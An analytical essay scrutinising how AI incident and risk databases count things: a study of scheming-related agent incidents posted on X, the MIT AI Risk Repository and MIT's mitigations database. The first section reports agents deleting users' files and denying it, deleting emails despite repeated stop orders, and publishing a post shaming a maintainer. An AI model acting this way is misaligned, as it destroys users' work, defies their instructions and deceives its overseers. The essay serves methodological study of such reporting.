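The incident databases rely mostly on news reports, and journalists seldom cover an AI agent that deletes a programmer's files and then denies it. People who use such agents often post screenshots on X. *Scheming in the wild*, by Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, used these posts to count what it calls scheming-related incidents. The study, funded by the UK's AI Security Institute, counted 698 incidents between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026, with 4.9 times as many in the last 32 days as in the first 32.

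### How posts became reports

The researchers define scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. Goals are misaligned if they differ from what the user, developer or deployer intended, and their pursuit is covert if the system conceals what it is doing. An incident with only one of these features still counts as "scheming-related", such as when an agent openly ignores an order to stop. The researchers don't report how many of the 698 incidents had both. For comparison, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list kept by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, has 44 incidents, of which 25 involve both overreach and deception.

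The search found 3,391,950 posts that contained an AI term, a word suggesting either scheming or alarm, and an image or a link to a shared chat. A cheap language model, told to keep doubtful cases, cut these to 183,420. The paper's abstract describes all the remaining posts as transcripts, although the search required only an image or a link.

A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then scored each remaining post from 0 to 9. A post scored 4 if the behavior was unusual but an innocent explanation remained plausible. It scored 5 if the evidence was clear and a scheming-related explanation was more plausible than an innocent one, even if the evidence was partial or the behavior minor. The researchers kept the 895 posts that scored at least 5, or about one in 205.

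The score combines the strength of the evidence with the seriousness of the behavior, so the same deletion could score 4 with a cropped screenshot and 5 with a full log.

### From 895 reports to 698 incidents

The researchers merged reports of the same incident in three stages.

| Stage | Incidents remaining | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Reports scoring at least 5 | 895 | |
| 1. Cluster reports with similar summaries | 809 | −86 |
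| 2. Merge clusters that share a product and type of action | 690 | −119 |
| 3. Review the largest groups | 698 | +8 |

The first stage used short summaries of the posts that the scoring model had written. Software scored how similar the summaries' wording was, much as in the pooling of the three databases, and grouped posts with an average score of at least 0.45. The researchers call this semantic clustering, but it compares vocabulary, so it doesn't match "wiped" with "erased".

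The second stage merged two clusters if they shared a product or company and a type of action (for example, Claude and deleting data), all their posts fell within a 60-day period, and their average similarity was at least 0.15.

In the third stage, the researchers reviewed groups of three or more posts, which the main text describes as 14 viral incidents. They call the review manual but list Claude Opus 4.6 as software used for it, so a language model apparently did some of the work. The largest group had 112 posts about one agent, built with the open-source framework OpenClaw, that deleted or archived hundreds of a user's emails despite repeated orders to stop.

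The review merged two groups of posts about an agent that had published a blog post shaming a software maintainer for rejecting its code. It also split up a group of six posts about Claude deleting data, because each post described a different user's loss. The losses included a database, a set of bookmarks and a downloads folder.

The other split looks mistaken. The paper counts five posts about the coding tool Replit as five incidents, but its appendix describes one as a later report of a database deletion already on the list and another as a follow-up to a wiped codebase, also on the list. A third is a round-up of failures by several products. The five posts therefore describe two Replit incidents, and the total is three too high.

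The database deletion also appears to be one that Fortune reported in July 2025, before the collection period began. If so, the researchers counted it in the month someone posted about it rather than the month it happened.

### Wrong merges and missed merges

Suppose Ana posts on 3 December that Claude deleted her photo folder while tidying her laptop. On 10 January, Ben posts that Claude deleted his invoice folder while tidying his. The posts involve the same product and action, use similar words and are 38 days apart, so the second stage counts the two deletions as one incident. Nobody reviews the group because it has only two posts.

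If Cara posts a similar complaint on 20 February, the software can add it to the group through Ben's post, even though Ana's was 79 days earlier, because the 60-day limit applies to each pair of clusters, not to the chain they form. The group now has three posts, so a reviewer has a chance to separate them.

The opposite error, counting one event as two, occurs when people describe the same event differently. Suppose a baker posts that the coding tool Cursor deleted the shop's order records. A friend shares a cropped screenshot and writes that an AI assistant destroyed a small firm's sales history. The two summaries have few words in common, and the friend's post doesn't name a product, so neither automated stage joins them. Each post then forms its own group, which is too small for review.

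The paper's counts limit how many incidents wrong merges could have hidden, although the paper doesn't calculate this. Nine viral incidents account for 161 of the 895 reports. The other 734 reports became 689 incidents, so wrong merges among them could have hidden at most 45. There is no similar limit on missed merges. At least 644 incidents, or 92% of the total, come from a single post each, and the third stage didn't check whether any of those posts described the same event.

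Shaffer Shane and colleagues tested agreement on how to score posts but report no test of agreement on how to group them into incidents. Two experts scored 52 posts with a weighted kappa of 0.70, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.77 against their consensus. A pairwise test of grouping should leave out the email story, because its 112 posts account for about 97% of all the pairs of posts that the researchers grouped together.

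### Would the growth survive a recount?

The researchers counted 65 incidents from 12 October to 12 November and 319 from 9 February to 12 March, a 4.9-fold increase. They compare this with two baselines from X over the same periods. Posts that passed the first screening increased 1.7-fold, and posts that expressed a negative reaction to AI increased 1.3-fold.

The paper's statistical tests show that chance is very unlikely to explain the increase. But the tests take the 698 incidents as given, and the paper includes no recount with a different similarity threshold or score cut-off. The published figures still allow a rough check.

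Without merging, the number of reports would have grown by a factor of between 3.0 and 7.9. Merging removed 197 reports, at least 116 of them from the email and blog-post stories. The blog-post story dates from mid-February, and the ID number of the X post cited for the email story dates that post to late February, so the final window would have had at least 435 reports without merging. If the other 81 had all fallen in the first window, that window would have had 146 reports, and growth would have been 435/146, or 3.0. If all 197 had fallen in the final window, growth would have been 516/65, or 7.9.

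More aggressive merging would have to remove about 208 of the final window's 319 incidents, and none of the first window's, to bring growth down to the 1.7-fold baseline, which seems unlikely. Wrong merges were probably more common in the final window, because a busy month has many more pairs of similar posts, so undoing them could raise the growth figure.

The choice of window matters more. Subtracting the two windows from the total leaves 314 incidents for the 88 days between them.

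| Period | Days | Incidents | Incidents per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 October to 12 November | 32 | 65 | 2.0 |
| 13 November to 8 February | 88 | 314 | 3.6 |
| 9 February to 12 March | 32 | 319 | 10.0 |

The daily rate in the middle period was only 1.8 times the rate in the first window, so most of the increase came late. A regression in the appendix uses all 152 days and estimates growth of about 47% a month. Over the 120 days between the midpoints of the two windows, that compounds to about 4.8 times, close to the headline figure. However, the regression assumes steady growth, which would have produced about 150 incidents per 32 days in the middle period, compared with the actual average of 114.

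The total depends heavily on the score cut-off.

| Lowest score counted | Incidents | Share of published total |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 698 | 100% |
| 6 | 182 | 26% |
| 7 | 30 | 4% |
| 8 | 1 | 0.1% |

The paper doesn't break these scores down by month, so readers can't calculate growth at a higher cut-off. If 26% of the first window's incidents also scored 6 or more, the new baseline would be only 17 incidents, and changing a few scores would alter the growth rate considerably.

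The agreement test gives limited reassurance about the cut-off. Weighted kappa squares the gap between scores, so confusing a 4 with a 5 counts as 1 and confusing a 0 with a 5 counts as 25, though either mistake adds or removes an incident. The researchers also chose the 52 test posts to include examples of each behavior, whereas only one in 205 of the posts they scored reached 5. If the model had wrongly raised one in a thousand of the rejected posts to a 5, the number of reports would have grown by a fifth.

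### More failures, more users or more posting?

Even a perfect count of incidents on X would not show whether AI systems had become more likely to scheme. The number of recorded incidents depends on how much people use agents, how often the agents fail, what share of those failures users post about, and what share of those posts contain evidence clear enough to score 5. Growth in the count is the product of the growth in these four factors.

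Suppose people give agents twice as many tasks and the agents fail at the same rate. Suppose also that the share of failures users post about rises by a factor of 1.6, and the share of those posts with a clear screenshot rises by a factor of 1.5. The incident count would then rise by a factor of 2 × 1.6 × 1.5 = 4.8, although the agents behaved no worse.

When the researchers controlled for the daily numbers of screened posts and negative posts about AI, growth in incidents remained statistically significant, but the daily rate fell from 0.013 to 0.008. Over 120 days, that lowers the increase from about 4.8-fold to about 2.6-fold. But more than 99% of the screened posts scored below 5, so their number mostly reflects general discussion of AI misbehavior and doesn't measure how many tasks people gave to agents.

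Use of agents probably grew a lot during the period. The researchers list several releases, including OpenClaw in November 2025 and new coding models from OpenAI and Anthropic in February 2026. They acknowledge that more capable models, wider use, changes in reporting or a greater propensity to scheme could each explain the increase in reported incidents. To estimate propensity, they would also need the number of interactions in which a model could have schemed but didn't.

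Some press coverage presented a count of incidents as a rate of misbehavior. Common Dreams, a news site, reported that AI systems were disobeying commands "nearly five times as often as they did in October", but the researchers had measured only the number of incidents they found on X.

The researchers also caution that screenshots can be fake and that users of X are disproportionately technology professionals, so coding agents are probably overrepresented. Many people never report what happened to them, often because their work is confidential, so the researchers think the true rate of such behavior is almost certainly higher than their data suggest. They compare their approach to the UK's Yellow Card scheme, which lets patients report reactions to medicines. Such reports can reveal problems worth investigating, even though some may be unreliable.

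They also accept that it is hard to distinguish scheming from incompetence. One coding agent that was asked to clear a cache deleted everything on a user's drive, perhaps because it misunderstood the instruction. Bordoloi (2026) denies that any AI is scheming, cheating or lying in *Research finds AI 'scheming' is increasing*. On that view, the 698 cases belong in a different category, but the deleted files and ignored instructions would still be worth counting.

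### Later counts

The project continues as the Loss of Control Observatory. It recorded 306 incidents in July 2026, up from 158 in June, and 1,664 so far that year, according to the Chinese technology news report *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (IT之家, 2026). The News International (2026), in *AI loss of control incidents hit record high as researchers warn of growing risks*, called the July figure a record.

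Yet July's total was lower than the 319 incidents in the paper's final window. Both statements can be true if the record is for calendar months, because the 32-day window covered parts of February and March. The observatory may also have changed its method.

June was also a low starting point. If the count of 1,664 incidents runs to the end of July, the first five months of the year averaged 240 a month, and July was only 28% above that. Growth did not continue at the paper's pace of 47% a month, which would have put July at around 1,900 incidents.

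The observatory cautions that its figures depend on how widely people use AI tools and how willing they are to report problems, according to InternetUA's *Кількість випадків неконтрольованої поведінки штучного інтелекту подвоїлась за місяць* (2026), a Ukrainian news report.

The OECD monitor has also recorded these findings, but it groups many cases into one entry. Its entry *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026) covers the paper's nearly 700 cases, and *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) covers the roughly 300 from July. Adding the observatory's total to the monitor's would count these cases once individually and again as part of a news story.

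## The MIT AI Risk Repository: counting risks or counting documents

The MIT AI Risk Repository counts risks that people have warned about, whereas incident databases count events that have happened. Its researchers collect published frameworks, documents that arrange AI risks into a structured list, and copy each item into a single database. In the journal version of their paper, published in March 2026, Slattery and colleagues report 1,725 entries from 74 documents.

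The MIT AI Risk Repository paper uses its database to describe which risks the literature covers. The 2025 version gives each topic's share of the entries and the share of documents that mention it. These two measures rank some topics very differently.

### How a framework becomes entries

The researchers record each framework in a spreadsheet with columns for the risk category, the subcategory, their descriptions and the page number. Categories and subcategories both count toward the total. A framework that lists leaked data and inferred data under a privacy heading would therefore supply three entries, while one that lists the same two risks without a heading would supply two.

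The researchers kept each framework's own divisions. This rule leaves few boundaries to judgment, but it doesn't settle how deep to go when a framework has many levels. AIR 2024, one of the 13 frameworks added in December 2024, has more than 300 categories, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Updates* (2024). Yet all 13 together added only about 300 entries. Whoever extracted AIR 2024 must have stopped well above its finest level. Entering every category would have nearly doubled the size of the update.

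The researchers also don't merge entries from different frameworks. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a rival framework designed for auditors, criticizes the repository for listing equivalent concepts separately and for putting harms, such as discriminatory outcomes, on the same level as organizational causes, such as a lack of diversity in development teams. In the 2025 version, 40 documents mention unfair discrimination and supply about 85 entries on it. The journal version nevertheless refers to "1,725 distinct risks", a claim the extraction method can't support.

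After extraction, a reviewer codes each entry under two taxonomies. The Causal Taxonomy records whether a human or an AI system causes the risk, whether the cause is intentional, and whether the risk arises before or after deployment. The Domain Taxonomy places the entry in one of seven domains, such as misinformation, and usually in one of 24 subdomains. An entry that fits several domains goes into the most relevant one.

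Some entries receive no code. The researchers discarded 87 because they didn't fit the definition of a risk, including one that read "governance - regulation" without explaining how regulation was a risk. Another 136 had too little information to be coded with the Causal Taxonomy. All of these entries remain in the total of 1,725, of which only 1,506 have a domain. In Krippendorff's terms, the researchers published a count of segments before deciding which ones were relevant units.

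### What the researchers checked

The first search produced 17,288 articles. Before screening them, two researchers independently judged the same 23 randomly selected articles and agreed on 21, or 91%. One researcher later read the full text of the 91 articles that remained, and a second checked 10% of them and agreed every time.

Both results are less reassuring than they look. Very few of the 17,288 articles were relevant, so two people who rejected almost everything would agree most of the time. The full-text check covered only about nine articles, and two reviewers who disagreed on one article in five would still have a 13% chance of agreeing on all nine.

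More importantly, both checks concern which documents to include, so they don't show whether two people would divide a document into the same entries. Five researchers piloted the extraction spreadsheet together and calibrated their decisions on a sample of articles, but the paper doesn't report how closely they agreed. They then extracted entries individually and met to discuss difficult cases. A single reviewer coded each entry. Since December 2024, one author has both extracted and coded the entries for each update.

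Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that doing the extraction and coding in duplicate would reduce the risk of error. They also call for a study of whether outsiders can categorize risks reliably with their taxonomies, which would test the labels but not the extraction.

There is a second count of the same frameworks, although nobody designed it as a test. The first version of the repository had 777 entries from 43 frameworks. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025), which compared a downloaded copy of the repository with risks named by developers, reports 967 risks from 43 frameworks. The second total is almost a quarter higher, even though the extraction had already been done, and Guetzkow's U for the two totals is 190/1,744, or 0.11. The catalog's researchers may have counted spreadsheet rows that Slattery and colleagues left out, or the spreadsheet may have changed.

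A direct test would take little effort. Two people could separately extract the entries from the same ten frameworks and match them by page number. The sample should include some frameworks with more than two levels, where the written rule gives the least guidance.

### Ranking the seven domains

The 2025 version covers 1,612 entries from 65 documents. The first two columns below come from Slattery and colleagues. The last column is calculated from them, using the 1,409 entries that had a domain and the 63 documents that supplied codable risks.

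| Domain | Share of entries | Share of documents | Entries per document that covers the domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 26% | 75% | 8 |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 19% | 76% | 6 |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 16% | 71% | 5 |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 15% | 70% | 5 |
| Privacy and security | 12% | 68% | 4 |
| Human-computer interaction | 7% | 49% | 3 |
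| Misinformation | 4% | 46% | 2 |

The domains rank in almost the same order by entries as by documents, with only the top two trading places, but the gaps between them are very different. AI system safety has 6.5 times as many entries as misinformation, but only 1.6 times as many documents mention it. The rest of the difference arises because documents that cover safety average about eight entries on it, compared with about two for misinformation.

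Those extra safety entries may come partly from closer attention to the subject and partly from dividing it more finely. The domains also differ in breadth. AI system safety has six subdomains, ranging from unreliable software to the welfare of AI systems, while misinformation has two. Dividing each domain's share of entries by its number of subdomains puts privacy and security first, with 6% per subdomain, and AI system safety fourth, with a little over 4%.

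### Subdomains that change places

The two measures disagree much more about individual subdomains.

| Subdomain | Share of entries | Rank by entries | Share of documents | Rank by documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of capability or robustness | 9% | 1 | 56% | 4 |
| Exposure to toxic content | 8% | 2 | 33% | Tied for 14 |
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 6% | Tied for 5 | 63% | 1 |
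| Compromise of privacy | 5% | Tied for 7 | 59% | 2 |
| Multi-agent risks | 3% | Tied for 15 | 5% | 23 |
| Competitive dynamics | 1% | Tied for 21 | 21% | 20 |

Toxic content drops from second place to a tie for fourteenth when documents are counted instead of risks. The documents that cover it have about five entries on it each, compared with about two for unfair discrimination, probably because frameworks for testing chatbots list hate speech, violence, sexual material and other kinds of content separately. Separate entries help people writing test questions, who need examples of each kind, but they don't show that more people are concerned about toxic content than about discrimination.

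The reversal between the last two rows rests on very few documents. Multi-agent risks arise when AI systems interact, such as collusion between trading programs. Competitive dynamics refers to companies or countries cutting corners in a race to develop AI. The percentages in another of the paper's tables are consistent with 46 entries for multi-agent risks and 19 for competitive dynamics. The multi-agent entries come from three documents, and the competitive dynamics entries come from 13.

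One of the three documents, a report by Hammond and colleagues, deals only with multi-agent risks and probably supplied most of the 46 entries. The repository's rules exclude documents about a single category of risk, so a stricter reading might have kept this report out. Multi-agent risks would then have made up well under 3% of entries, and perhaps a smaller share than competitive dynamics.

Counting documents has problems too, because a framework that mentions a risk in one line counts as much as one that devotes a chapter to it. Successive versions of the same work also count separately. The repository includes both the interim and final editions of the International AI Safety Report, and three related frameworks by Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind, of which the 2021 and 2022 versions cover the same 13 subdomains. Counting the three DeepMind frameworks as one document would lower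 the share of documents that cover toxic content from 33% (21 of 63) to 31% (19 of 61). The effect is small here, but it would grow if more teams published annual editions.

### From 777 entries to 1,725

The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) lists the four versions released so far. The table combines that list with totals from the papers and a calculated average number of entries per new framework.

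| Version | Frameworks in total | Entries in total | Frameworks added | Entries added, as announced | Entries per added framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 43 | 777 | 43 | 777 | 18 |
| December 2024 | 56 | Over 1,000 | 13 | About 300 | 23 |
| April 2025 | 65 | 1,612 | 9 | About 600 | 67 |
| December 2025 | 74 | 1,725 | 9 | About 200 | 22 |

The nine frameworks added in April 2025 made up 14% of the documents at the time but supplied more than a third of the entries. A chart of total entries would show a surge that spring, although the number of frameworks grew by less than in the previous update.

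The total rose by 113, from 1,612 to 1,725, but the announcement reported about 200 additions. The announced figure may include everything new, while the total also reflects removals and mergers. It may also include spreadsheet rows that are not counted as risks in the paper. The 87 entries discarded because they were not risks can't explain the similarly sized gap, since they were already part of the April total.

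The breakdown in the journal version doesn't settle the matter. It lists 1,480 entries with causal codes, 136 with too little information and 87 discarded. These add up to 1,703, 22 short of the stated total, whereas the equivalent figures for April add up exactly. Until the researchers publish a list of changes, the totals are a safer measure of growth than the announcements.

Adding documents that divide risks finely can also create apparent trends. Between the repository's first version and its 2025 version, misinformation fell from 7% to 4% of entries, while the share of documents covering it rose from 44% to 46%. Human-computer interaction fell from 8% to 7% of entries, while the share of documents covering it rose from 41% to 49%. Misinformation's share of entries fell because the number of its entries barely changed while the rest of the database roughly doubled. Someone who read only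 the shares of entries would wrongly conclude that researchers were losing interest in both subjects.

### Are AI systems or people to blame?

In the first version, the researchers attributed 51% of coded entries to AI systems and 34% to humans. ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks* took this to mean that "it's the machine's fault". In the 2025 version, the shares were 41% and 39%, and Slattery and colleagues described AI and humans as about equally responsible. In the journal version, they are 42% and 38%.

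AI's lead over humans as the attributed cause of risk therefore shrank from 17 percentage points to two in less than a year. The new frameworks may attribute risks to humans more often, or they may have supplied more entries each. The paper's tables don't list how many entries came from each document, so the published figures aren't enough to separate these explanations exactly. Two assumptions allow a rough estimate.

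If the researchers gave causal codes to 86% of the entries in the first version, as they did later, then the entries added by April 2025 were about 32% AI-caused and 44% human-caused. The 22 new frameworks averaged 38 entries each, compared with 18 for the original 43. The middle row below shows the result if the new frameworks had also averaged 18, assuming the added entries had the same mix of causes in both updates.

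| Version | AI-caused | Human-caused | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 51% | 34% | 17 |
| 2025, with new frameworks averaging 18 entries | 44% | 37% | 7 |
| 2025, as published | 41% | 39% | 2 |

On these assumptions, the content of the new frameworks accounts for about ten of the 15 points of change, and their finer division for about five. Finer division would account for nearly nine points if the December 2024 frameworks had the same mix as the original ones, because the April frameworks would then have caused the entire shift.

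A change of coder could also have contributed. Three authors coded the original entries, while a single author extracted and coded the entries for each update. Without entries coded by more than one person, a difference in coders' habits would look the same as a difference between frameworks.

Counting documents is little help with this question because, of the 65 documents, 61 mention at least one AI-caused risk and 55 mention at least one human-caused risk, so at least 51 mention both. It would be better to calculate each framework's share of AI-caused risks and average those shares. As the covariance formula shows, this average differs from the share of all entries when longer lists tend to have higher or lower shares than shorter ones. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, the database links every entry to its source, so anyone who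 downloads it can calculate this average.

Even that average would partly reflect phrasing, because Slattery and colleagues code each entry as its source words it. If a framework warns that "the model generates" biased text, they record the AI system as the cause, even if the framework's authors hold the developers responsible. The researchers give this example among the limitations of their work.

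### How much does the best framework miss?

MIT's computer science and AI laboratory (CSAIL) announced the repository with the claim that even the most thorough framework leaves out about 30% of the risks found across all the frameworks. The figure appears to come from the first version, where the broadest framework covered 16 of 23 subdomains, or 70%, so the missing 30% is a share of subdomains, not entries.

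That framework, by Gabriel and colleagues, covers all seven domains, so it has no gaps when coverage is measured by domain. Every framework omits nearly all of the repository when coverage is measured by entry, because the repository doesn't merge equivalent entries. A framework with 50 of the original 777 entries would contain about 6% of them, even if it mentioned every kind of risk.

The subdomain is a sensible compromise between these extremes, but the result depends on how the researchers divided the subdomains and which documents they had found. The broadest framework covers 19 of 24 subdomains in the 2025 version and 20 in the journal version. The share that the broadest framework misses has fallen from 30% to 17%, partly because the researchers added broader documents. These figures don't measure how serious the missing risks are, since a framework loses one subdomain whether it leaves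 out environmental harm or weapons development.

### The case for keeping each source's divisions

Slattery and colleagues defend their method by saying they wanted to capture what each document's authors had written without adding their own interpretation. Every entry comes with a quotation and page number, so readers can check it against the source. If the researchers had merged entries they considered equivalent, readers would have had to trust decisions they couldn't easily inspect.

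Merging risks would also be difficult. The journal version gives the example of "privacy", which in one framework means that a model might leak its training data and in another means freedom from government surveillance. Merging by name would combine these two different problems, while merging by meaning would require someone to decide how similar two risks must be to be merged. The AI Incident Database shows how much judgment such decisions involve.

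The researchers describe the repository as a catalog, not an argument that some risks matter more than others. Its percentages show how the literature presents risks, and the database has no data on their likelihood or severity. The researchers also say that including a risk does not mean they endorse its original framing.

This is a good defense of the database as a reference work, since a duplicate entry is only a small inconvenience to a reader, but it is a weaker defense of the percentages. Anyone describing how the literature presents risks must still choose whether to count entries or documents. Following the sources closely determines where each entry begins and ends, but it doesn't justify giving a framework with 67 entries almost four times the weight of one with 18.

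The journal version also goes beyond description in places. Slattery and colleagues suggest that regulators could use training requirements to address the share of risks attributed to human decisions, and technical standards to address the share attributed to AI systems. The distinction between the two kinds of measure is useful, but the shares are not evidence of how much effort each deserves. The researchers make this point themselves in another passage, where they note that the right balance between risks before and after deployment depends on evidence about frequency and severity.

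### Judging probabilities from a list

The researchers recommend using the 24 subdomains as a checklist in design reviews and suggest combining the taxonomy with expert ratings to set priorities. People who do this will estimate the importance of risks using categories that someone else chose. Psychologists have studied how the choice of categories affects judgment.

In *Fault Trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start. Engineers use such diagrams, called fault trees, to organize the ways a system can go wrong. Participants estimated how many of every 100 failures to start belonged to each branch. Some saw the full tree, which had six named branches and a seventh for all other problems. Others saw a tree with three of the named branches removed.

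Removing a branch from the diagram doesn't make cars more reliable. If people had allowed for the missing branches, they would have moved those branches' share to "all other problems". The table gives the average estimates, rounded to the nearest percentage point.

| Cause | Full tree | First short tree | Second short tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26% | 43% | Not shown |
| Starting system | 20% | Not shown | 36% |
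| Fuel system | 19% | 31% | Not shown |
| Ignition system | 14% | Not shown | 34% |
| Other engine problems | 8% | 12% | Not shown |
| Vandalism | 5% | Not shown | 7% |
| All other problems | 8% | 14% | 23% |

Based on the full tree, participants should have given "all other problems" 47% in the first short tree and 61% in the second, but they gave it 14% and 23%. They shifted most of the removed branches' share to the branches they could still see.

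Expertise didn't solve the problem. Car mechanics who saw a short tree assigned 22% to "all other problems". When a fuller tree listed the missing causes separately, mechanics assigned the same group a total of 44%.

The researchers also presented one branch as two, and participants gave the two together a larger share than they had given the original. Adding detail to a branch without splitting it had only a small effect. The shares depended most on how many separate items people had to assign a number to.

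Suppose experts divided 100 points among the repository's categories according to how much harm they expected from each, starting with the same number for every category. AI system safety and misinformation would each start with 14 points if the categories were the seven domains, but with 25 and eight respectively if they were the 24 subdomains. Experts would adjust these figures, but the fault-tree results suggest that many would not adjust them enough.

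Estimating why cars don't start differs from assessing AI risks, and experts with good data on a risk may depend less on the list. The effect could also be stronger for AI, because many of the risks have no record of past failures that could be used to correct a poor estimate. An organization could test this by asking one group of experts to rate the seven domains and another to rate the 24 subdomains, then adding up the second group's ratings by domain. If these totals differed substantially from the first group's ratings, the ratings would partly reflect how the researchers had divided the list.

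Omissions are harder to detect because nobody rates a missing category. The 2024 version of the taxonomy had no subdomain for multi-agent risks. An expert using it as a checklist would have had to think of those risks unprompted, and the car study suggests that most people would have given them too little weight.

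## Lists of safeguards: when two measures are one

The MIT group behind the risk repository also maintains a database of safeguards, which it calls mitigations. In *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025) collected 831 of them from 13 documents published between 2023 and 2025. Duplicates on a list of safeguards can make AI look safer than it is, the opposite of the effect that duplicates can have on a list of risks.

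### How a recommendation becomes an entry

Saeri and colleagues count any action that makes a risk less likely or less harmful as a mitigation. They gave each one an identifier, a name and usually a description, copying the source's words where they could. If the source had no name for a measure, they wrote one.

Some sources number their own measures, so there is little to decide about how to count them. The Unified Control Framework lists 42 controls for companies that use AI, and it supplied 42 entries. A bill or a narrative report may not number its measures, so the researchers had to judge where one ended and the next began. Their paper gives no rule for compound recommendations such as "Test the model and publish the results," which could be one entry or two.

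The researchers left at least some compound recommendations whole. One entry, from risk-management standards by Barrett and colleagues, is a recommendation that developers apply controls throughout a system's life, with auditing, red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and staged release as examples. The taxonomy has one subcategory for testing and auditing and another for staged deployment. The combined entry is in neither, and is one of 16 that the researchers could not classify. Splitting it into three would raise the total number of entries to 833 and the number for staged deployment from eight to nine.

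The researchers call the 831 mitigations "distinct", but the counts for the 13 documents add up to 831, so no entry belongs to two documents. If several documents recommend the same measure, it apparently counts once for each document.

### Counts by category and by document

The taxonomy has four categories, divided into 23 subcategories.

| Category | Subcategories | Entries | Share of entries | Documents |
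|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operational process | 6 | 295 | 36% | 13 |
| Governance and oversight | 7 | 248 | 30% | 13 |
| Transparency and accountability | 6 | 171 | 21% | 13 |
| Technical and security | 4 | 101 | 12% | 12 |
| Not classified | | 16 | 2% | 8 |

Operational measures outnumber technical ones by almost three to one, yet nearly every document covers both. (The transparency subcategories add up to 173 entries, two more than the category's total, apparently a slip.)

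A few documents supplied most of the entries. The longest list comes from a profile on generative AI by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the second longest from a UK government guide to safety processes for advanced AI.

| Source | Entries | Share of entries |
|---|---|---|
| NIST profile | 203 | 24% |
| UK government guide | 170 | 20% |
| Next three documents | 250 | 30% |
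| Other eight documents | 208 | 25% |

The next three are the Future of Life Institute's scorecard of AI companies (87 entries), a catalog of risk sources and measures by Gipiškis and colleagues (83), and the standards by Barrett and colleagues (80). The other eight range from 51 entries (a survey of expert opinion) to 10 (SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed). If every document had equal weight, each would contribute 8%.

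The NIST profile and the Barrett standards both build on NIST's general framework for managing AI risk. Together they supply 34% of the entries, and some of their recommendations probably overlap.

Unified Compliance, a vendor that maps legal and technical standards to a common set of controls, divides the NIST profile differently from MIT. It finds 121 mandated controls and another 112 that it considers implied. Replacing MIT's 203 entries with the 121 mandated controls would reduce the database to 749 entries, while using all 233 would increase it to 861. The difference of 112 entries is larger than the whole technical and security category. Neither organization's count is an error, because Unified Compliance has a different purpose and some of its controls might not meet MIT's definition.

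### Which safeguards are rarely mentioned?

Saeri and colleagues report that testing and auditing is the most common subcategory. An earlier version of the study, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), lists the subcategories in the last five rows below as "rarely mentioned". The ranks are calculated from the published counts.

| Subcategory | Entries | Rank by entries | Documents | Rank by documents |
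|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and auditing | 127 | 1 | 12 | 2 |
| Risk management | 125 | 2 | 13 | 1 |
| Data governance | 57 | 3 | 7 | Tied for 12 |
| User rights and recourse | 19 | Tied for 17 | 5 | Tied for 19 |
| Environmental impact management | 11 | 19 | 5 | Tied for 19 |
| Whistleblower reporting and protection | 10 | 20 | 7 | Tied for 12 |
| Model alignment | 9 | 21 | 5 | Tied for 19 |
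| Staged deployment | 8 | Tied for 22 | 5 | Tied for 19 |
| Conflict of interest protections | 8 | Tied for 22 | 3 | 23 |

Testing and risk management are the two most common subcategories on both measures, but a gap of two entries is too small to rank one above the other. Four of the five rare subcategories are also near the bottom on both.

Whistleblower protection is the exception. Seven documents, more than half, mention it. The same number mention data governance, which has almost six times as many entries. The taxonomy gives four examples of whistleblower measures: anonymous reporting channels, guarantees against retaliation, limits on non-disparagement agreements, and external services that handle complaints. If each of the seven documents had listed those four separately, the subcategory would have 28 entries and tie for 13th place. User rights appears in only five documents, but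 its 19 entries kept it off the earlier list. The later paper points out how few documents cover user rights.

The paper also says that each of the five rare subcategories makes up less than 1% of the 831 entries. That is true only of the two with eight entries each, since 1% of 831 is 8.3.

Data governance could rank high because of the two longest documents, the NIST profile and the UK guide. Seven documents mention it. If these two are among them, they could have supplied as many as 52 of its 57 entries, with one from each of the other five. The published totals don't show whether they did. However, the database records the source of each entry, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How can we reduce the risks of AI?*, so a reader could check by removing the two documents and counting again.

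The MIT researchers highlight how few measures fall under model alignment, which covers technical methods for making AI systems follow human values and intentions. Such measures are scarce whether one counts entries or documents, but this result depends on where the taxonomy separates alignment from model safety engineering, which includes training models to withstand attacks and removing hazardous knowledge from them. Merging the two subcategories would give 47 entries, enough for fifth place. The researchers acknowledge that their category boundaries affect these frequencies and that a rarely mentioned safeguard may still be important or widely used.

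### What language models got wrong

The researchers originally planned to rely heavily on language models. They asked Claude 4 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus and ChatGPT o3 to list the mitigations in a source document, then compared the lists with an author's own extraction. The models missed some mitigations and occasionally combined several into one or invented new ones.

All three are errors in units. Missing or inventing a mitigation is a mistake about what counts as one, and combining several is a mistake about where one ends and the next begins. These errors can cancel out in the total. If a document contains 50 mitigations and a model misses four, merges three pairs and invents seven, the model's list will also have 50 entries, but only 40 of them will match the human list.

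After finding the problems partway through, the researchers reread the documents to check the entries, and people made the final decisions about extraction. The researchers still used models to suggest a subcategory for each entry, with a confidence score and a justification, and an author accepted or changed each suggestion.

Saeri and colleagues found the models more useful for this second task, which they attribute to people having reviewed every classification. They don't report how often the models were wrong on either task, so the trial doesn't show that models were better at assigning labels than at identifying units. Wrong labels are easier to catch than missing entries, though, because a reviewer can check a label by reading one entry but has to go back to the document to find a missing one.

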